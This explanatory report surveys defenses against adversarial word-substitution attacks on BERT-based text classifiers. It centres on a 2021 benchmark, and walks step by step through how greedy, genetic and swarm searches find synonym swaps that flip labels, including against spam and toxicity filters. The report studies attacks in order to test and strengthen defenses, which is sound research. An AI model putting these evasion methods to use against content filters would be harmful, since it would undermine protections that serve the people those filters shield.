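# Benchmarking Defenses Against Adversarial Word Substitution in Text Classifiers

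## What is a word substitution attack, and when does a defense work?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or science for a news item. A word substitution attack replaces a few words of the text with near-synonyms until the classifier gives a different label, even though a human reader would still choose the original one. Spam filters and toxic comment detectors are text classifiers, so some people have a practical reason to attack them. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but they usually tested each one against only a few attacks, with settings that varied from paper to paper. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defenses against the same attacks under the same limits. This report calls that comparison "the 2021 benchmark".

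The classifiers are neural networks that first turn each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word. They use these vectors to compute a score for every label, usually a probability, and output the label with the highest score. BERT, the model that the defenses in the 2021 benchmark are meant to protect, learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabeled text before engineers train it further on labeled examples.

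Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so an attacker can easily find possible substitutes for a word among its neighbors. These neighbors aren't always synonyms. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found that in some embeddings "better" is the nearest neighbor of "worst". Several attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are further adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

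### The attack condition

Write x for the original text, y for its true label and f for the classifier. An altered text x′ is a successful adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y  and  Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε_min.

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε_min is the lowest similarity the evaluator accepts. Most attacks compute Sim with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors. In a pure substitution attack, x′ also has as many words as x, and each new word comes from the synonym set of the word it replaces.

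The similarity score stands in for a human judgment, and the condition only makes sense if y is still the correct label for x′. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of an invalid attack. If an attacker changes "she" to "he" to fool a model that identifies gender, the correct label also changes.

Evidence on how often word substitutions preserve a text's original label or meaning depends on what experimenters asked readers. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had 20 volunteers label 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where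 4 means "agree". The same attack averaged 2.70, and a later one called TextFooler averaged 3.28. The two results are compatible, since a review can stay negative while its meaning changes. But some substitutions are plainly bad, as when TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" in an example from Morris and colleagues. When they tightened the similarity thresholds to fit human judgment and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

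*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports the same problem in the substitution methods themselves. In four widely used methods, a large share of the replacements are ungrammatical or change the meaning, in part because synonym lists ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. A classifier is correct to change its answer when "riveting" becomes "baffling", so a defense that prevents the change does not improve the classifier.

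### Greedy search, step by step

An attacker altering the review "The plot was dull and the acting terrible" might leave "the", "was" and "and" alone and have three substitutes for each of the other words: story, storyline or narrative for "plot"; boring, tedious or dreary for "dull"; performance, performing or playing for "acting"; awful, dreadful or horrific for "terrible". Each of these four words can then take four forms, counting the original, which makes 4^4 = 256 variants, one of which is the unaltered review. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general count of altered texts as (T + 1)^W − 1, for W words with T substitutes each.

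A program could easily try all 255 combinations here. With twenty replaceable words there would be about a trillion, and the film reviews in IMDB, a standard test set, average more than 200 words. Attackers therefore search for a combination that works instead of trying every one, and the most common method is a greedy search. The following example uses invented scores.

1. Rank the words by importance. The attacker submits the review as it stands and gets a score of 0.93 for "negative". Then the attacker submits it again with one word deleted at a time. Without "terrible" the score falls to 0.58, without "dull" to 0.71, without "acting" to 0.89 and without "plot" to 0.91.
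2. Try the substitutes for the top word. "Awful" gives 0.92, "dreadful" 0.84 and "horrific" 0.63.
3. Keep the most damaging one. "Horrific" stays in the text, although the label is still negative.
4. Go on to the next word, and stop when the label flips. With "horrific" in place, "boring" gives 0.62, "tedious" 0.57 and "dreary" 0.46. The last score is below one half, so the classifier now answers "positive".

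The result is "The plot was dreary and the acting horrific." It took eleven queries: one for the original, four for the ranking and six for the substitutes. The search saves queries by never revisiting a substitution, so it can miss combinations that would work. If the only combination that flipped the label had been "dreadful" with "narrative," the attacker would have missed it, having already chosen "horrific."

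The ranking step mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* They also tested the attack with words chosen at random instead of by ranking, holding the share of altered words fixed. BERT's accuracy after the attack on AG News, a set of short news items, was 80.8% with random choice and 12.5% with ranking. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text if necessary. On Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, a random order flipped the prediction for 53.9% of texts, and ranking by deletion did so for 54.3%. A random order seems to reach the influential words eventually, but it changes many others first.

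### Six attacks

TextFooler follows the four steps closely. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings and drops any that are a different part of speech or that push the sentence below the similarity threshold. If several candidates flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) proposed the PWWS attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It replaces words with synonyms from WordNet and can also swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. To rank words, it takes the drop in the correct label's probability caused by each word's best substitute and multiplies it by a weight based on how far that probability drops when the word is made unknown to the model. An important word with no harmful synonym therefore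 ranks lower.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that measures each word's importance by masking it, then uses a second BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, which a fixed synonym list ignores. The second BERT receives the sentence with the target word still in it, because if the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The model still does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack needs a dictionary to filter out the antonyms.

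TextBugger is only partly a word substitution attack. It finds the most important sentences, then the important words within them, and tries five edits on a word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character such as "0" for "o", and replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbors in an embedding. The 2021 benchmark nevertheless uses it as one of its three attacks, along with TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

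The other two attacks maintain a population of altered texts. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 altered copies of the text and runs for up to 20 generations. Copies with a higher score for the wrong label are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then receives one more substitution. The substitutes are close neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings, and a language model screens them for fit with the surrounding words. *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit that later comparisons rely on, includes the attack with the same population size and number of generations.

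Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimization (PSO). Each "particle" is a version of the sentence that moves, word by word and partly at random, toward its own best version so far and the best version across all particles. Their substitutes come from HowNet, a database that breaks each sense of a word into minimal units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same units as a sense of the other. This gives more candidates than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words.

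New attacks often change the source of substitutes and the search method together, and then nobody can tell which of the two raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues held the first fixed and varied the second. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with WordNet substitutes and no cap on queries, they found:

| Search method | Texts flipped | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
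| Greedy, every remaining word tried at each step | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, keeping the 8 best texts at each step | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| PSO | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Greedy search with deletion ranking takes less computation than PSO, but for about a fifth of these reviews it fails to flip the classifier's label where PSO succeeds. The genetic algorithm does no better here than a plain greedy search, which takes a fraction of the computation.

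### What the attacker can see

All six attacks are score-based, meaning they can work from the classifier's scores alone. A white-box attacker also has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to changes in each word's vector. TextBugger has a white-box version that uses gradients to rank the words, so it doesn't need to delete them. Even with gradients, the attacker must still search for substitutions because a slightly shifted word vector normally corresponds to no word, whereas every pixel in an image can be shifted slightly in the direction that hurts the classifier most.

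A hard-label attacker sees only the final label. In the running example, deleting either "terrible" or "plot" would return "negative", so the first step of greedy search gives no information about which word matters more. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. The attacker replaces the words at a random 30% of positions with random synonyms until the label flips. The attacker then restores original words one by one, as long as the label stays wrong, and improves the remaining text with a genetic algorithm. A defense that only makes the scores uninformative may therefore stop a greedy score-based attack but leave every harmful variant for another attacker to find.

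### Four measures

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test texts correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker skips the 60 texts that are already misclassified and flips the labels of 700 of the other 940. That leaves 240 correct labels, so accuracy under attack is 24%. The attack success rate is 700 out of 940, or about 74.5%. The fourth measure, the query count, is the average number of times the attacker submits a version of a text to the classifier.

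The success rate can mislead when classifiers differ in clean accuracy. If a second classifier gets only 600 of the texts right and the attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, the success rate is 66.7%. That looks better than the first classifier's 74.5%, but only 200 correct answers remain, an accuracy under attack of 20%. Accuracy under attack is the safer figure to rank by because it also counts the errors the classifier made before the attack.

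Query counts also need careful interpretation, because they grow with the length of the text. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted 357 queries per AG News item, which averaged 43 words, and 1,134 per IMDB review, which averaged 215 words. But a higher count on the same texts suggests that the classifier is harder to break.

Classifiers without a defense do poorly under attack. In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%, with a success rate of 79.6% and 317 queries per text. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 10.3%. (The benchmark takes clean accuracy from the full test set and the other measures from 1,000 texts, so the numbers do not match exactly.) These attacks were run under limits that the original TextFooler paper did not impose.

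### Failed attacks and proofs

A defense works on a given text if the classifier correctly labels every variant the attacker may use. Robust accuracy is the share of texts for which this holds. Defenders want to know this number, but texts of ordinary length have too many variants to test one by one.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy because an attack may test only some of the possible substitutions. In the running example, a greedy search that went through all four words without success would have tested 12 of the 255 altered reviews. The review would count as correct under attack, though any of the other 243 might flip the label. How tight the bound is depends on how hard the attacker searched. If a better search flips 60 of the 240 surviving texts in the calculation above, accuracy under attack drops from 24% to 18% with no change in the classifier.

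Defenses supported by this kind of evidence are called empirical. Most change how the model is trained, for example by adding attacked texts to the training data or by shifting the word vectors during training. A later attack can always lower their measured robustness, especially an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defense.

A certified defense comes with a proof, for a particular text, that no substitution within a stated set can change the answer. The share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is only a lower bound because the methods of proof are cautious: a text without a certificate may still be safe. If the defender in the example can certify 150 of the 1,000 texts, and the best attack so far leaves 180 correct, robust accuracy lies between 15% and 18%. In general,

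certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

A certified guarantee holds only if the proof covers the substitutions the attacker can make. A certificate that covers "awful", "dreadful" and "horrific" as replacements for "terrible" does not extend to "atrocious". Li and colleagues point out that all but one of the certified defenses they review assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym set. They consider this unrealistic because defenders can't dictate which words an attacker will use.

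## How can defenses be compared fairly?

A classifier's accuracy under attack depends on both the defense and the limits on the attacker. A defense that keeps accuracy at 60% when the attacker may change three words is not necessarily better than one that keeps it at 40% when the attacker may change ten. Before the 2021 benchmark, published results usually came from attacks with different limits, so readers could not tell how much of a gain came from the defense.

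### Why nobody could rank the earlier results

Li and colleagues found that earlier papers on defenses differed in the source of synonyms, how many queries an attacker could make and the largest share of words the attacker could change.

The attacks follow different rules. In *TextAttack*'s catalog of published attacks, PWWS and PSO may use any substitute from their dictionaries but can't replace very common words such as "the". TextFooler's substitutes must also pass its checks on similarity and part of speech. Sometimes even the rules of a single attack are in doubt. Jin and colleagues gave 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, but according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the code they released uses 0.5.

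Such details can greatly change a result. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same undefended BERT on Yelp reviews, changing only the source of substitutes and some of the checks. The search flipped BERT's predictions for 33.7% of the reviews when the substitutes were neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings, 54.3% when they came from WordNet, and 91.9% when they came from HowNet. A useless defense tested with the embeddings could therefore easily look better than a good one tested with HowNet.

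Morris and colleagues found that the genetic attack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's greedy search when both followed the same rules, although TextFooler's higher published success rate had suggested the opposite. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time under TextFooler's rules, compared with 91.1% for the greedy search. Under much stricter rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. Changing the rules moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with less than four for changing the search.

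Earlier studies also tested SAFER, DNE and ASCC, three defenses that rely on lists of synonyms, against attackers who used the same lists. Li and colleagues found that knowing the attacker's list in advance raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points under TextFooler on AG News.

### The limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues therefore gave every attacker the same four limits. The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84, and the attacker may consider at most 50 synonyms per word. For a text of L words, the share of changed words is

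ρ = (number of positions where x and x′ differ) / L,

and it may not exceed 30% on AG News or 10% on IMDB. Finally, the attacker may submit at most 50 × L queries. For texts of average length, the limits come to the following:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average text length | 44 words | 208 words |
| Minimum similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Synonyms per word | 50 | 50 |
| Share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
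| Words changed in an average text | about 13 | about 21 |
| Queries for an average text | 2,200 | 10,400 |

The greedy attack on the review "The plot was dull and the acting terrible" changed two of its eight words, or 25%, which the AG News limit would allow but the IMDB limit would not. Even within these limits, an attacker can construct far more variants of a text than it has queries to test. If every word had 50 usable synonyms, an average AG News text would have more than 10^32 variants with exactly 13 changed words.

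Li and colleagues chose the number of synonyms and the share of changed words by testing five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos instead of synonyms. On AG News, they held the share of changed words at 30% and raised the number of synonyms. Accuracy hardly fell any further beyond 50 synonyms, so they chose 50. They set the share of changed words in a similar way.

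This procedure leaves the attacks at close to full strength against a model with no defense. It may weaken them more against a defended model, since an attacker might need a 60th synonym or a 14th changed word to break it. Li and colleagues drew these curves only for the undefended model. Still, the 30% limit is not especially tight. Chiang and Lee, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that TextFooler changes about 9 of 38.6 words, or 23%, in an average attack on AG News.

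The query limit follows from how greedy search works. The search replaces each word at most once, so with 50 synonyms per word, a text of L words requires at most about 50 × L queries. In practice, the search uses far fewer. The highest average for any attack and defense in the benchmark was 662 queries on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB.

The query limit matters much more for the genetic attack and PSO. Li and colleagues tried both in preliminary runs and dropped them because they were slow and did poorly under the limit. They also argue that allowing a massive number of queries would be unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate under such attacks. Limiting queries is a sensible way to keep a comparison computationally manageable, but a classifier that fails after 30,000 queries is still vulnerable to anyone who can submit that many.

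The similarity limit of 0.84 comes from a correction to TextFooler's code. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, Jin and colleagues measured the angle θ between two sentence vectors but forgot to divide it by π. Their code in effect required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows an angle of up to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. With the division, that angle gives a similarity of 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.84. Its cosine is about 0.88, so a limit of 0.84 is looser when applied to the cosine, the measure that Li and colleagues describe.

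TextAttack's version of TextFooler also compares only a window of 15 words around each change. It compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up without breaking the limit.

### The rest of the design

Every defense in the main comparison protects BERT. Li and colleagues kept three of the five greedy attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, because they performed strongly against the undefended model. An accuracy near 30% on a random sample of 1,000 test texts has a margin of error of about three points either way, so small gaps between defenses are weak evidence that one is better.

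The attackers' synonym lists come from counter-fitted embeddings, except that BERT-Attack generates its own substitutes. Defenses that need a synonym list use GloVe embeddings without counter-fitting. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list contains 73% of the defenders' synonyms. These figures don't show how many of the attackers' substitutes a defender has prepared for, which would be more useful to know.

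Adversarial data augmentation keeps an advantage over other defenses because it adds attacked texts to the training data, which requires knowing the attack in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but they list the method alongside defenses designed without that knowledge. When a defense combines answers on many altered copies of a text, they average the raw scores instead of counting votes, because voting would hide the information that a score-based attack needs.

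The eleven defenses compared include FreeLB++, which the benchmark's creators developed themselves. Testing every defense under the same attack settings makes it harder for them to favor their own method, but others still need to repeat the comparison.

### What the protocol leaves out

No attack in the benchmark is adaptive, meaning tailored to the defense it is tested against. An attack that works well on ordinary BERT may fail on a defended model because its search method doesn't suit that model, even when the model has an obvious weakness. Using the same attack on every defense makes the results comparable, but the attack may still be better suited to testing some defenses than others.

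All three attacks also use greedy search, but a better search would sometimes fit within the same limits. Short film reviews average about 20 words, so the benchmark's formula would allow about 1,000 queries for each. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on such reviews with beam search, again keeping eight texts at each step. With counter-fitted neighbors, beam search used 175 queries on average and changed BERT's label for 21.8% of the reviews, compared with 17.0% for greedy search with deletion ranking. With HowNet, it used 632 queries on average and changed the label for 81.2%, compared with 53.6%. How much the benchmark's attacks missed therefore depends heavily on their source of synonyms.

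The benchmark also gives one figure per defense, without showing how much it would vary if the model were retrained. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each of their augmented datasets and found that robustness varied widely between random starting points, and even between stages of the same training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have reported a gain from adversarial training because they trained only one model and were lucky.

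The 2021 comparison covers two datasets and one model, which is a narrow basis for general advice. The benchmark *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) calls that comparison limited in scope and adds datasets, tasks, models and recent defenses. It focuses on defenses that need no synonym list and work with any model architecture.

### Do the limits preserve meaning?

A limit on similarity is useful only if texts that pass it still mean the same thing to a reader. Morris and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate how well attacks preserved meaning. They sampled 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and dataset and collected ten ratings of each. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when two texts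 share most of their words.

To find limits that match human judgment, they first asked people about pairs of words and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated attacked texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 0.84 because the two use different sentence encoders.

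With both limits and a grammar checker in place, the average rating of TextFooler's texts on IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, while the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%. It was 45.0% when they removed only the limit on sentence similarity, and 15.0% when they removed only the grammar checker.

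The benchmark's four limits do not include a minimum similarity between words, so many of its successful attacks would probably fail under rules like these. But a strict limit also rejects some good substitutions, so the drop in the success rate overstates how many attacks were invalid. The workers also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common rating.

Chiang and Lee show why automatic limits let so many bad substitutions through. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, they examined the 30 nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. A cap of 50 "synonyms" per word therefore admits mostly words that a dictionary would not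 list as synonyms. However, Chiang and Lee identified synonyms using WordNet, which omits some acceptable substitutes, so the true share of acceptable substitutes is probably somewhat higher.

The sentence encoder does not detect substitutions that change a text's meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a text with random common words, the similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Requiring a minimum word similarity excludes antonyms and random words, but it barely separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong one. It also favors different forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which usually break the grammar. Grammar checkers miss many of these errors. In sentences where Chiang and Lee had corrupted an average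 of 4.37 verbs, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word substitution attacks, run with their original settings on three sets of film and service reviews. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labeled the sentiment of each, and judged whether a computer had altered it.

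The participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label, compared with 88.8% of the originals. The results differed widely between attacks:

| Texts shown | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses a BERT model to propose substitutes. Participants who read BAE's texts were barely better than chance at naming the original sentiment. TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as the originals did, although most people noticed something wrong with them. TextBugger was not among the nine attacks.

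Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that when an attack changed more words, the text looked more suspicious and was less clear, but people did not mislabel it more often. The benchmark's cap on changed words may therefore make attacks harder to notice without doing much to preserve the correct label, since a single badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

Invalid texts make a defense look weaker than it is. Suppose BERT-Attack changes the classifier's prediction on 500 of 1,000 texts. In the survey, the gap between its texts and the originals was about 18 points. If the correct label had changed for 18% of the 500, 90 of the apparent errors would not be errors, and measured accuracy under attack would be nine points too low. The ranking of defenses would be reliable only if the share of invalid texts were similar for all of them. *TaeBench* (2024), a study of attacks on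 toxic comment detectors, notes that neither Chiang and Lee nor Dyrmishi and colleagues showed the benefit of filtering out invalid texts.

The survey covered only sentiment, in texts of at most 50 words. Its figures may not apply to a 208-word IMDB review, where the unchanged words give a reader more evidence of the sentiment. They also don't apply directly to AG News, since a report on a football match is still recognizably about sports after several clumsy substitutions.

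### Other human studies

Results from smaller studies differ on how valid the attacked texts are. Jin and colleagues tested their own attack, TextFooler, and found that people gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs, where the reader decides whether one sentence follows from the other. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of several attacks, judges rated TextFooler's texts as slightly more fluent than the originals in one setting.

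Crowd workers in *AdvExpander* (2020) were less successful. When asked whether two questions meant the same thing, they were right about only 71.5% of the pairs that TextFooler had altered. One bad substitution changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". Substitutions probably invalidate the original label more easily in tasks like this than in sentiment classification, because the answer can depend on a single word.

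Later studies disagree on whether TextFooler or BAE produces more valid texts. In *SSCAE* (2024), a majority of the student judges chose the correct label for 83.4% of TextFooler's texts on one dataset and 74.2% on another. BAE scored slightly higher on both, at 84.8% and 75.3%, which is hard to reconcile with its poor result in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The two evaluators in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) found TextFooler's texts more valid than BAE's, which matches the larger survey.

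Some of the disagreement comes from the judges and the original texts. In *LimeAttack* (2023), a study of a hard-label attack, two judges correctly labeled 76.7% of the altered film reviews, compared with only 81.2% of the originals. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that in a small test on financial news, only 59% of texts from a new paraphrasing attack kept their label, as did 50% from its strongest competitor. The researchers note that such tests have no standard settings and that results depend on the instructions, the dataset and how lenient the judges are.

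## How does adversarial training on word embeddings work?

Five of the eleven defenses in the 2021 benchmark, including FreeLB++, use embedding-space adversarial training. During training, they shift the vectors of a text's words in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to label the shifted text correctly. Shifting vectors instead of replacing words saves much computation. The word-substitution attack TextFooler averages 317 queries per AG News item, so attacking each of the 120,000 training items once would take about 38 million queries. A gradient gives the most harmful direction for all the words of a text at once, and these methods usually compute it only a few times per text.

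### The objective and the update

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss at the worst shift within a limit:

min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here x is a text, y is its correct label, and X holds one embedding vector for each word in x. The shift δ has the same shape as X. The classifier f has parameters θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data D. The bound ε limits the Frobenius norm of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This limit applies to the whole text, so if a shift of norm 0.01 is spread equally over the 44 words of an average AG News item, each word's vector moves by 0.01/√44, or about 0.0015.

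No formula gives the worst shift directly, so these methods approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs toward a higher loss here. Each step is

δ_{t+1} = Π_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ( δ_t + α · g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖ ).

The gradient g(δ_t) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current shift δ_t. Dividing it by its length keeps only the direction, and α sets the length of the step. The projection Π shrinks any shift longer than ε to length ε and leaves shorter ones unchanged.

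For example, a single word might have a vector of two numbers and a shift that starts at zero. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 0.1 gives a shift of (0.06, 0.08). A norm bound of 0.01 then shrinks the shift tenfold, to (0.006, 0.008).

Suppose the next gradient is (4, −3). The second step adds (0.08, −0.06), for a total of (0.086, −0.052), and the projection shrinks this to about (0.0086, −0.0052), which leaves little of the first step. When the bound is much smaller than the step length, extra steps can change the shift's direction but can't make it longer.

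### Four methods and their aims

PGD-K takes K such steps and then updates the parameters using the loss at the final shift. Researchers developed this kind of training to make image classifiers robust, but it often lowers clean accuracy. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of up to 10% and 15% on two standard image sets. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy in language models, so Zhu, Cheng and colleagues designed FreeLB to do that rather than to improve security.

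FreeLB starts from a small random shift and repeats three operations K times:

1. Compute the loss at the current shift, along with its gradients for the model's parameters and for the shift.
2. Add 1/K of the parameters' gradient to a running total.
3. Use the shift's gradient to take one step, as in PGD.

After K rounds, FreeLB updates the parameters once, using the average of the gradients from all K rounds. If K is 3 and the gradients for one parameter are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it uses 0.6. PGD-K discards the parameters' gradients from the intermediate steps, although computing them takes almost no extra work. FreeLB's update is like training on K copies of each text, each with a different shift. FreeLB never trains on the shift produced by the last step, because the loop ends before it computes the loss there. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score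 from 78.3 to 79.4.

Li and Qiu (2020) also aimed mainly at clean accuracy in *TAVAT*. Their method, TA-VAT, adds to FreeLB's shift a second one that is specific to each word. It keeps a table with one shift for every item in the vocabulary. When "terrible" appears in a new text, its shift starts where training last left it instead of at random. TA-VAT also multiplies each word's shift by the length of that shift divided by the length of the longest shift in the text. If the longest is 0.04, it multiplies a shift of length 0.01 by 0.25, so words that matter little to the answer barely move.

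On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, BERT's accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TA-VAT. TA-VAT's accuracy was 73.0% when only the table of shifts was removed and 72.5% when only the scaling was removed.

InfoBERT is the only one of the four designed to make language models robust. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term trains the model to keep information about the label and discard information about the exact word. Ideally, the later layers would then receive similar representations for "terrible" and "dreadful".

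The second term uses one gradient to rank words by how strongly their vectors affect the loss. It excludes the most sensitive words, which an attacker would target, and the least sensitive, such as punctuation. It then ties the vector for the whole sentence more closely to the remaining words, for example those between the 50th and 80th percentiles. These terms work with ordinary training or with FreeLB.

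Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool undefended models, without rerunning the attack on the defended models. On altered sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, a large version of BERT scored 0.0% with ordinary training, 46.6% with FreeLB and 50.8% with InfoBERT and FreeLB combined. However, TextFooler had altered these pairs to fool the ordinarily trained BERT, and RoBERTa, a related model with no defense, scored 56.6% on them. Much of the gain may therefore occur only because an attack tailored to one model works less well on another.

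A fairer comparison uses the texts altered to make RoBERTa misclassify them. On those, BERT scored 44.9% with ordinary training, 50.5% with FreeLB and 52.6% with the combination, gains of about six and eight points.

### Removing the norm bound

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the norm bound and with more steps. Li and colleagues first varied only the bound, on AG News:

| Method | Norm bound | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
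|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD-K | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD-K | 1 or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Under TextFooler, removing the bound raised FreeLB's accuracy from 30.5% to 45.8% and PGD-K's from 21.8% to 45.2%. The last figure may be wrong. Li and colleagues list it with an attack success rate of 55.3%, but the two are consistent only if the classifier labeled more than 100% of the texts correctly before the attack. If the success rate is right, accuracy under attack was about 42.5%, still a gain of more than 20 points.

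FreeLB's results in the other columns are less favorable. Removing the bound lowered its accuracy under BERT-Attack by about one point, which is within sampling error, and its clean accuracy by half a point, or about 38 of the 7,600 test items. Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise as the bound increases, which describes PGD-K better than FreeLB.

A bound of 1 gives the same results as no bound because the shift never becomes that long. Each step has length α, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

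‖δ_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖δ_t‖ + α.

Starting from zero, the shift after t steps can be at most tα long, where α is the step length. It reaches that length only if every step points the same way. In the example above, the two steps are at right angles, so without a bound the shift is 0.14 long instead of 0.2.

FreeLB starts from a random shift δ_0, so after t steps of length α the total shift is at most ‖δ_0‖ + tα. The derivation by Li and colleagues omits the starting term, which is usually small. According to *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, the benchmark's code defaults to a step length of 0.03 and a starting size of 0.05. With these settings, the shift after thirty steps is at most 0.95, just below a bound of 1. FreeLB++ therefore still limits the shift, but the limit now depends on the number of steps.

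### How many steps?

Li and colleagues varied the number of steps for FreeLB++ and for PGD-K++, their name for PGD-K without the bound. Accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at 5 steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at higher step counts, 30 for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD-K++. Both measures declined beyond their peaks.

For the main comparison, they report setting the "step size as 30 and 10" on AG News and IMDB. This appears to mean the number of steps, since a step length of 30 would be a thousand times the default.

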